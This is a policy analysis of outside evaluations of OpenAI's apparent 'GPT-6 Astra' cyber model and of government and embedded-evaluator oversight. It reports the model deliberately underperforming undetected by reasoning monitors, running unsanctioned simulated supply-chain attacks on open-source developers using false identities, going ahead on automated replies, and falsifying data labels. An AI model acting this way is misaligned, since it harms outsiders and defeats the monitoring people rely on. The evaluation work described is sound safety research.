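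Vetting delays access. Shao reports that nine weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI was using Blue to give more organisations and individual researchers access to what it still called early testing of the model's defensive uses. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco were among the first to use GPT-6 Cyber. Firms like these have contacts at OpenAI and staff to handle an application, which a two-person consultancy or a volunteer project may lack.

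How much a small team loses depends on the work. Jared Atkinson of the security firm SpecterOps, who had early access, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber finished in under a day what earlier models had not solved after weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI published his comment in its own announcement, so it is hardly neutral, but if it is even roughly right, delays of months matter. In August, however, Blue customers already had the better model for finding flaws and writing them up. The loss is greatest for people who need a working exploit to convince a vendor that a flaw is serious.

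OpenAI has tried to reduce the cost in two ways. Its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for those who protect essential services. The company also says it devotes significant computing power to finding and fixing flaws in open-source software for free. The free fixes seem more promising for volunteer projects, because they can receive a tested patch without applying, but OpenAI still chooses which projects get help first.

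### How long gating buys time

Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed, according to TechCrunch's reporting in The Vanguard USA. The strength of this complaint depends on how far open-weight models lag behind. In mid-2026, AISI estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months. Counting from Astra's release on 3 September, an equally capable open-weight model would arrive between January and April 2027. An open-weight equivalent of GPT-6 Cyber would arrive between March and June. British officials also reportedly expect comparable open-weight models in 2027.

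The gap may already be narrower on some tasks. In a test by Vals, a company that benchmarks AI models, a restricted OpenAI model reportedly achieved about 81 percent of its objectives, compared with 73 percent for a DeepSeek model that anyone can download. An eight-point lead offers little protection on a single objective, but it grows when an attack needs several steps to succeed in a row. If five steps each succeeded independently at those rates, the restricted model would complete the whole attack 35 percent of the time and the downloadable one 21 percent. A 21 percent success rate would still be more than enough for an attacker with many targets.

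Other developers also restrict access to their models. Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber guardrails through its Fairwind programme, and Anthropic has Project Glasswing. Each company does its own vetting, so an impostor whom OpenAI rejects can apply to another.

A few months' head start helps only if defenders use it. Maintainers would have to fix about 147 flaws a month to get through all 588 newly found Linux flaws within four months of GPT-6 Cyber's release, and users would then have to install the updates. OpenAI's proposed patches make that more realistic than it was for the maintainers whom Glasswing's reports overwhelmed in the spring. Flaws that nobody has searched for by then will remain open to anyone who downloads the first comparable model.

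Once anyone can use an unrestricted model of similar strength, refusing the same help to an unvetted defender protects very little and still loses the defender time. The case for opening Blue and Red more widely should therefore get stronger as open-weight models catch up. This argument does not apply to the monitors that stop an agent from exceeding its authority, so OpenAI could loosen the tiers and keep the monitors. OpenAI's account of the programme includes no schedule or test for making that change.

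## What outside testers found about Astra

OpenAI rated Astra Critical and released it based mainly on its own tests, but several outside organisations also examined the model. In August, OpenAI had promised to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities. Irregular measured how well Astra could hack. AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deception in AI models, studied how it behaved, and four private red-teaming firms tried to get past its safeguards. AISI later tested both Astra and its successor on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range.

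| Test | Who arranged it | Model and safeguards | Time spent | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular: hacking skill | OpenAI and Irregular | Astra; safeguard settings not published | Not published | OpenAI in summary, Irregular in its own report |
| AISI: behaviour and written reasoning | OpenAI and AISI | Astra before release, reportedly without cyber classifiers | "Limited", according to AISI | OpenAI on 3 September, AISI on 28 September |
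| Apollo Research: deception | OpenAI and Apollo | A near-final Astra | Three days | OpenAI |
| Four red-teaming firms: safeguards | OpenAI | Astra with its safeguards | Not published | OpenAI |
| AISI: Zero Energy | AISI | Astra and a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, cyber safeguards off | 10 to 13 November for GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI |

OpenAI summarised all the pre-release work in its system card, so it chose which results appeared on launch day. Irregular and AISI also published their own accounts, which are more useful as a check because readers can compare them with OpenAI's version.

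The table does not include CAISI, the American government's testing body. The main part of OpenAI's system card contains several results from AISI but none from CAISI. CAISI does test cyber capability, since AISI lists a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, an open-weight model. CAISI may have tested Astra privately, but the public cannot use an unpublished result to judge the rating.

### Irregular's results

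FrontierCyber, one of Irregular's three test suites, uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The model receives a goal that Irregular can verify, but nobody plants a flaw or prepares a route to the goal. Some challenges require finding a new vulnerability, and others require exploiting a known one in a realistic configuration.

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also reports the results by difficulty, which it predicted in advance.

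| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |

The experts' difficulty labels did not predict the models' results very well. Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. The tasks that are difficult for people may differ from those that are difficult for a model, so a developer should be careful about ruling out a capability because a model failed tasks that experts had labelled as very hard.

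Astra failed all seven Elite challenges. If it had the same 39 percent chance on each of them as on a Hard one, this would happen only about 3 percent of the time, so the Elite challenges were probably harder for Astra too. But seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35 percent, so they do not show that Astra cannot solve challenges this hard.

During these tests Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. One was in a widely used open-source database and let an attacker with network access run commands on the server. Another, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app change or delete text messages when it had permission only to read them. Irregular is disclosing the flaws to those responsible for the affected products and has withheld the technical details. It estimates that each success cost about a third as much as with Sol, assuming the same price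 per token.

On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete simulated attacks, Astra succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on average, compared with 27 percent for Sol, and completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Anthropic reported a higher figure, 67.6 percent, for Claude Opus 5.5, a publicly available model, with safeguards off. If the two companies' figures are comparable, a model can match Astra on this test without its developer treating it as exceptionally dangerous, so the labels that different companies put on their models are a poor guide to which model is better at hacking.

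Irregular's third suite consists of 22 shorter tasks, of which Astra solved 20 at least once. Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack. It also succeeded in every attempt to find and exploit flaws, while Sol succeeded in 85 percent. In evasion, however, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol 51 percent, so Astra was apparently no better at avoiding detection, which matters a great deal in an attack on an organisation with a competent security team.

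### What counts as hardened

Irregular concluded that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This seems to contradict OpenAI's rating, because both routes to Critical require success against hardened systems.

Part of the difference lies in the meaning of "fully hardened", which Irregular does not define. Its browser test gives some idea of what the phrase excludes. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run its own code. Irregular had switched off the browser's content sandbox, which confines such code, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it. Irregular was right not to count this as a complete compromise.

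In OpenAI's own browser test, Astra did get past that barrier. OpenAI reports a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself when the browser opened a web page. Astra eventually did this on the browser's official release, with its normal protections. It would be hard to argue that such a browser is not hardened, so the two companies seem to differ in their results as well as in how they use the word "hardened".

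Differences in elicitation could explain why Astra failed in Irregular's tests but succeeded in OpenAI's. OpenAI gave Astra 41 hours in total on the browser and let it run up to 64 assistants. Irregular has not published its limits for each challenge, but with more than 200 challenges, it is unlikely to have allowed that much for every one. The targets also differed. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests therefore do not disprove its success in OpenAI's.

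The two sets of evidence also support different parts of the first Critical criterion, which requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Irregular tested Astra on many real systems, but Astra did not succeed against a fully hardened one. OpenAI's expert-led tests covered only two hardened systems, a browser and an operating system. Together, the results come close to meeting the criterion only if we assume that Astra could do to many other hardened systems what it did to these two.

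Irregular's findings therefore do not refute the rating, but they would not have justified it alone, and the decisive evidence still comes from OpenAI. OpenAI has withheld the names of the two products while their makers fix them, and neither Irregular nor AISI reports repeating OpenAI's tests. Until someone does, outsiders have to take that evidence on trust, although OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate a finding that delayed its own product.

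### Failures that may be deliberate

OpenAI found that Astra, when told to underperform on tests, can do so without being detected, so a failed test is no longer strong evidence that the model lacks a capability.

The problem was worse on realistic work than on multiple-choice questions. In a software-engineering test, a monitor that read Astra's reasoning caught none of the deliberate failures when testers had told the model to avoid detection. One part of OpenAI's production monitoring, which also covers the model's actions, caught 2.1 percent. These low rates are unsurprising because a deliberate mistake in a program looks much like an honest one.

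AISI's tests help explain how Astra can do this. When AISI told models to follow a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, Astra complied in 93 percent of samples and Sol in 48 percent. Astra can also do more than Sol without writing down any reasoning. AISI estimated that, working this way, Astra could solve 30.9-minute competition mathematics problems half the time, compared with 3.6-minute problems for Sol, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. AISI did not test whether Astra evades monitors and makes no claim about that.

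Outside testers may be even less able than OpenAI to notice when a model fails a test on purpose. Customers normally see only summaries of a model's reasoning. AISI had intended to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations, but up to 80 percent of them were missing in its long simulated cyber tasks.

Nobody has reported that Astra deliberately underperformed on Irregular's challenges, and there is no particular reason to suspect it. The finding matters more for later models. If OpenAI wants to rate a similar model below Critical because it failed an outside test, the tester will need access to the model's full reasoning, or some other way to establish that the result reflects the model's full ability. Successful attacks do not need this check, because a model cannot produce a working exploit by underperforming.

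### Attacks outside the permitted scope

AISI's most troubling finding about Astra concerned its behaviour in a simulation. AISI built the simulation after the summer's incidents, including its own in July, to test whether a model would attack outsiders while working on a legitimate cyber exercise. The exercise was difficult, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so Astra could not reach any real system.

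In some runs, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. It wrote malicious code for an open-source project outside the exercise, used false identities to deceive the developers, and made useful contributions first to gain their trust.

Two different rates for this behaviour have circulated, and they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Comparison |
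|---|---|---|
| 60 of 499 (12%) | Runs with the behaviour when the instructions did not mention internet access | 2 of 500 (0.4%) when the instructions more explicitly ruled it out |
| 29.2% | Runs in which Astra completed an attack that nobody had asked for | 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol |

The first figure comes from AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card. The 499 samples are separate runs of the simulation, although some reports call them challenges. The second figure comes from AISI's publication of 28 September, as reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). Completing an attack is, if anything, a narrower category than starting one, so the higher rate probably reflects a change in the scenarios or instructions. Neither rate predicts how often Astra would do this in ordinary use, because AISI designed the exercise to elicit such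 attacks.

Clearer instructions reduced the rate about 30-fold. This supports one of AISI's lessons from its July exercise, in which it had not told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Such an instruction is easy to add and should be standard, but it isn't sufficient. If each of the 122 runs in the July exercise independently had a 0.4 percent chance of an attack, the chance of at least one would be 39 percent.

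In a subset of runs that were more likely to bring out the behaviour, Astra's reasoning addressed the scope of the exercise every time. Astra often asked the user for permission (81 percent), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27 percent), including when its reasoning had identified them as automated. Customers create much the same situation when they leave an agent running overnight with nobody there to reply.

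### The claim of better alignment

OpenAI says its tests as a whole show that Astra breaks security and safety rules less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. But AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attack activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Gooding finds OpenAI's comparison of the two generations unintentionally funny given the outside results.

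Both findings can be true, because an average can improve while one dangerous behaviour gets worse. OpenAI's claim is about an average over many kinds of restriction, and its own tests, including the honeypot, show large improvements. But a supply-chain attack on strangers is among the last behaviours that should get worse in a model with Critical cyber capability, and "better aligned" is a misleading summary for a customer who plans to use Astra for security work.

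Greater skill may account for some of the increase. The rate of completed attacks is the rate of attempts multiplied by the share of attempts that succeed. As a hypothetical example, if both models attempted an attack in 35 percent of runs, and Sol completed 18 percent of its attempts and Astra 83 percent, their rates of completed attacks would be about 6 and 29 percent. Those rates are close to what AISI found, even though Astra in this example is no more inclined to attack. This explanation would partly reconcile the increase with OpenAI's claim about alignment, but the attacks would be just as harmful, and a more capable model has to be less willing to misbehave to be equally safe.

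Astra's reasoning often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. OpenAI could also argue that the test is much weaker evidence about real life if Astra attacks outsiders only when it correctly believes they are not real. AISI accepts this and was running follow-up experiments. It also notes that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking real actions outside their scope. Because models can make this mistake, their belief that nothing is real is a poor safeguard.

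Astra may have attacked in AISI's simulation because it recognised that nobody could be hurt. But it may also have left OpenAI's honeypot alone because it recognised a test of its obedience, so anyone who discounts AISI's result for this reason should also discount the favourable honeypot result.

Other outside tests were more favourable to OpenAI. AISI found no case in which Astra sabotaged AI safety research unprompted. Apollo gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol a simulated research task about the welfare of AI systems. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 36 of 100. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

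Apollo did not consider such low rates substantial evidence either way. It had only three days for testing and could see Astra's reasoning for only two of them. That reasoning mentioned the possibility of a test in about half of the samples at the highest effort setting. OpenAI could easily have presented the fall from 36 percent to 0.17 percent as proof of better alignment, and it deserves credit for printing Apollo's caution next to the result.

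### Outside attempts to break the safeguards

The four red-teaming firms tested whether an attacker could get past Astra's filters and obtain help that OpenAI's policies forbid. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. A qualifying technique had to unlock such help, and for cyber requests OpenAI then checked how much of its hacking ability Astra retained under the jailbreak.

The second condition is sensible, because a trick that gets past the filters but makes the model useless is little help to an attacker. The firms also had better access than ordinary customers, since they could see which layer of the safeguards had blocked each request. However, OpenAI has not published how many hours the firms worked, and its own automated attackers, which apparently had more access, did find new ways to get help with exploits.

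The firms' failure is therefore reasonable evidence that the safeguards would slow down a skilled outsider for a while, but weaker evidence of how they would hold up against an attacker with months to spend. Of all the outside work before release, the firms' work bears most directly on whether the safeguards against misuse were good enough to sell Astra, and OpenAI published the least detail about it.

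### Zero Energy

On 1 December, AISI published the results of Zero Energy, a test relevant to the second route to Critical, which concerns complete attacks by novel means. The test simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps. It is much harder than The Last Ones, the range that Mythos Preview solved in April, because AISI planted no path to the goal. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

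The network's corporate, management and research sections have separate account systems. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. Each model starts on a machine connected to the network but has no login details. It has to obtain the password hash of the research section's main administrator account, which is a scrambled but still usable form of the password. AISI told the models this goal but gave them no hints.

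| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. A model that succeeds in 12 of 12 runs could still have a true success rate as low as 78 percent, so the models may not be quite as reliable as the table suggests, but the difference from Sol is clearly real. Engadget reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At that price, even a poor attacker could afford to use the model if they had it without its safeguards.

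The models also worked in a way AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. According to Zorz, they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools.

### The caveats

AISI published a long list of limitations. Some made the task easier than a real attack, but others made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect |
|---|---|
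| OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off | Shows what the model can do, and overstates what an ordinary customer could get from it |
| A configuration error gave the models access to internal systems | Easier: they could skip breaking into the outer machines |
| No person or AI responded to signs of an attack | Easier: the models could be noisy and slow |
| Credential Guard, which protects login secrets in Windows, was off | Easier |
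| Security updates dated from before September 2026 | Easier |
| The goal was one password hash | Easier: a real attacker would still have to use it |
| The network was small and had no cloud services | Unclear: there was less to search, but also less to attack |
| There were no real users or old, neglected systems | Harder: both often give attackers a way in |
| The models had no internet access | Probably harder |
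| AISI used limited budgets and no human guidance | Harder: attackers could improve on both |

The most serious of these is a router configuration error that let a model disguise its connections as coming from inside the network. The models could therefore reach protected servers directly, although they still had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise", the position of an intruder who has already got inside.

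The error weakens any claim that Astra can break into a hardened company from outside. It weakens the comparison between models much less, because GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same task and never succeeded. It also shows that experts can spend five months securing a network and still leave a hole in it. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports that AISI will strengthen the network's isolation in the next version and run separate tests of the models from outside and inside the network.

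The lack of defenders is nearly as important, especially because Irregular found Astra no better at evasion than its predecessor. Peter Haigh of the NCSC expects that defenders could detect such attacks, but detection helps only if they react in time. An intruder who needs 15 hours could finish between Friday evening and Saturday morning, when many companies have nobody watching.

Real networks are often weaker in other respects. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, the NCSC thinks the range was probably better protected than many company networks. Haigh considers it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British organisations on their own. This seems a fair reading of the evidence, because it doesn't extend to well-defended organisations and could be right even if some of the caveats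 matter.

### Zero Energy and the Critical rating

cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the models' experimental approach supports OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models are Critical. The second criterion has several parts, and Zero Energy supports some of them better than others.

- The model must work from a broad goal. AISI gave it one specific goal and no method, which seems close enough.
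- The strategy must be novel. The models devised techniques that AISI had not planned for, although, as with most attacks, they probably combined known ideas.
- The target must be hardened. The range had strong controls, but nobody was defending it and one important Windows protection was off.
- The attack must run from end to end. This is the weakest part, because the models started with internal access and finished once they had the password hash.

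Zero Energy makes the Critical rating more credible but does not settle it. Together with Irregular's results, it shows that Astra's abilities go well beyond the two products OpenAI's experts chose. However, no outside test has produced a complete attack on a fully hardened and actively defended target, so a strict reader of the framework could still rate Astra High. Even so, it would be unwise to wait for such an attack before requiring stronger safeguards.

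### A check that arrived after the release

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 89 days before AISI published the Zero Energy results. OpenAI may have learned of the results privately, but the public could not use them to judge the release. AISI published its full account of Astra's supply-chain attacks 25 days after the launch. OpenAI's system card had included the 12 percent figure, but the comparison showing that Astra did worse than its predecessor appeared only in AISI's later publication.

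The delay did little harm as far as Astra's rating was concerned, because OpenAI had already chosen its highest level. If OpenAI had instead rated Astra High and released it with weaker safeguards, Zero Energy would have exposed the mistake only after three months of public use. OpenAI could then have tightened its filters, but it could not have undone any attacks or recovered exploits that customers had already developed.

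The delay also left defenders less time. Open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, and 89 days is about 40 to 75 percent of that lag. The NCSC's advice to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as out of date would have been more useful in September. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because AISI did not resume most of its testing after the July incident until October.

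Even an earlier result from Zero Energy would have addressed only half of OpenAI's decision. OpenAI released Astra because it judged that the model's cyber safeguards were good enough, but the Zero Energy range cannot test that judgment because it measures what Astra can do with those safeguards off. To check the release decision, outside testers would have needed to attack the finished product, with enough time and access to find what OpenAI's own attackers found, and report their results before the launch date.

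AISI was faster with GPT-6.2 Astra. It ran its tests from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Four days would not be long enough to retrain a model or rebuild its safeguards, so the tests could have influenced the release only if OpenAI had been willing to postpone it.

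## Government tests, legal audits and embedded evaluators

AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra before its release because OpenAI agreed to hand the model over. Most other outside checks that governments and developers arranged in 2026 also depend on the developer's consent, and they differ mainly in what the outsider may see and publish. Only the European Union's AI Act gives an outside body an explicit power to evaluate a model and then take it off the market.

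### The American testing framework

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers to submit models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the agencies finished the framework on time and began discussing the next steps.

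A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model", meaning one whose cyber capability exceeds the government's threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) points out that the order gives this decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA knows more about breaking into computers than most civilian agencies, but it may also want such a model for its own operations. CAISI, which is part of NIST, already tests models before release under voluntary agreements with major developers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the new assessments may build on that work.

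If the NSA designates a model as covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

Designation has no automatic consequences. The framework measures capability but leaves the decision about safeguards to the developer. The order does not require the developer to delay the release, and it states that nothing in this part of it authorises a mandatory licence or permit. The developer and the government can choose the trusted partners together, but A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* notes that the order gives no criteria for the choice.

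The president probably could not have gone further. In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck calls voluntary review the "legal ceiling" on what the executive can do without Congress. He sees no obvious basis in existing national-security law for forcing developers to submit models. However, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline without testing it under any published standard. Developers therefore have some reason to cooperate with voluntary tests, as the alternative may be a sudden and much cruder intervention.

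OpenAI's August briefing on Astra came too early to show how the framework works. The company told officials about the model's delay in the same week that those officials briefed selected companies on the framework. Axios reported that companies still did not know how to approach the government, how long a review would take or who would have access to their models. The framework also did not define sufficient national risk or a state-of-the-art model, though it relied on both concepts. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing the delay, so a full 30-day review that began with the announcement would have ended after the launch. Because the benchmarking is classified, the public may never learn whether the NSA tested Astra or what it found.

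### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page with four layers of control. Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the process.

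The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. The audit would not check a capability rating such as Astra's unless the company asked for more. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, so each company chooses its own auditor. The auditor reports to the board committee, which is responsible for seeing that the company fixes any problems, and the four layers do not include publication.

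The companies had no deadlines until 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, gives the dates:

- by 31 December 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its internal controls;
- by 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have its board committee review compliance.

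An auditor hired at the deadline would have a month before the board's review, and for most of that month there might be no minimum standard to audit against. The first reviews will therefore depend heavily on what the companies' own staff report. The deadlines are also promises with no penalty for missing them, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

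Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the accord allows for its measures to become law. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due about 1 February.

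### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act goes much further than any American measure. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The Commission can demand documents and can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also seek access to the model through an interface or to its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

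Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. The code lists cyber offence among the risks that signatories must assess. Signatories must normally have both their own staff and qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. The independent evaluators examine capability and can also test safeguards, while the European Commission's AI Office receives the developer's argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

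The code exempts a developer from outside testing if its model is similar to, and no riskier than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The second exemption is realistic, because few organisations can test a model like Astra, but it allows models too advanced for the available evaluators to go without outside testing. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so it is of limited use against a model that attacks someone from inside a developer's own test environment.

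Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. State laws on frontier AI generally require developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, and an auditor working on that basis checks whether the developer complied with its own rules. Such an audit could usefully establish, for example, whether staff ran the promised tests and whether managers saw the results. It could not settle whether Astra was Critical, because OpenAI's definition is loose enough to allow either rating.

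Annual audits are also too infrequent to track cyber capability. If the doubling time AISI estimated in February 2026 holds, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete will grow almost sixfold between audits. Annual audits suit things that change slowly, such as who can overrule a release decision, but capability checks have to keep pace with the model's development.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The state can penalise developers that break these rules or make false statements, which puts some pressure on them to follow their own frameworks. The Act does not require an independent audit, so it does not give officials an outside opinion on whether those frameworks are adequate.

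Two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, deal with the people who certify or audit AI developers. In its original 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits over harm. The certifiers would have examined safeguards against standards in a plan that the attorney general had approved. The legal defence would encourage developers to accept scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405, in its 2025 form, would have created a public register of AI auditors, with rules on conflicts of interest and a way to report misconduct, but it would not have set out what the audits had to cover.

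ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. He described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents that it would not show an invited evaluator, but it usually begins after the harm, and a verdict may take years.

### METR inside Anthropic

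In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators who would work on the company's premises and see how it develops its models. Altman quickly endorsed the idea and made a similar pledge for OpenAI. Until then, outsiders had mostly tested finished or nearly finished models, or reviewed documents the developer had written.

Anthropic named Accenture, through its AI business Faculty, as its first embedded evaluator. METR followed in October under much clearer terms. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

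Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. These terms give METR more freedom to publish than the companies first wanted. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets.

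Anthropic is developing three levels of embedded evaluator, and METR is the only one on the highest level. Evaluators on the lowest level investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is on this level, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators on the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. An announcement that a developer has embedded evaluators can therefore describe very different arrangements, and the most important difference is probably whether the evaluators can publish without permission.

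METR had used a right of this kind before it embedded its evaluators. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected, among other things, to the small sample and broad questions of a staff survey that Anthropic had cited. The review was not about hacking, but it shows that METR is willing to publish an unfavourable verdict about a company whose cooperation it depends on. The verdict did not oblige Anthropic to do anything, and METR's new terms still do not let it stop a training run or a release.

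Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The comparison fits the daily presence and the access to staff, whom Anthropic encourages to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Unlike METR, however, bank inspectors have a regulator's authority behind them. The bank cannot ask them to leave, and the regulator can order it to change its conduct.

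### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI took longer and offered less. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September the company published four areas it wanted assessors to cover and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

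| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Can publish what staff tell it only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far | Covers less than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
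| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

All four projects study how models behave and whether OpenAI would detect misbehaviour, which is useful for containment, especially after the break-in at Hugging Face. None re-examines whether a model has reached the Critical level. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi also objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

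Apollo Research has made the largest published commitment of time. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months, or about 520 working days if all six work full time. The three investigators who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack spent at most 18 working days there. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not solely because a finding is unfavourable.

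Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is unusually open about the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have six weeks from early December, and OpenAI must approve each staff member. They can read the models' unedited reasoning and many past transcripts, and can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

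The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit because the most dangerous model of the summer was a research model that never left OpenAI. Under these terms, Transluce could tell the public nothing about a similar model. However, the Safety and Security Committee receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's leadership, so an alarming report could lead to a halt, but the directors would have to act on evidence that the public could not see.

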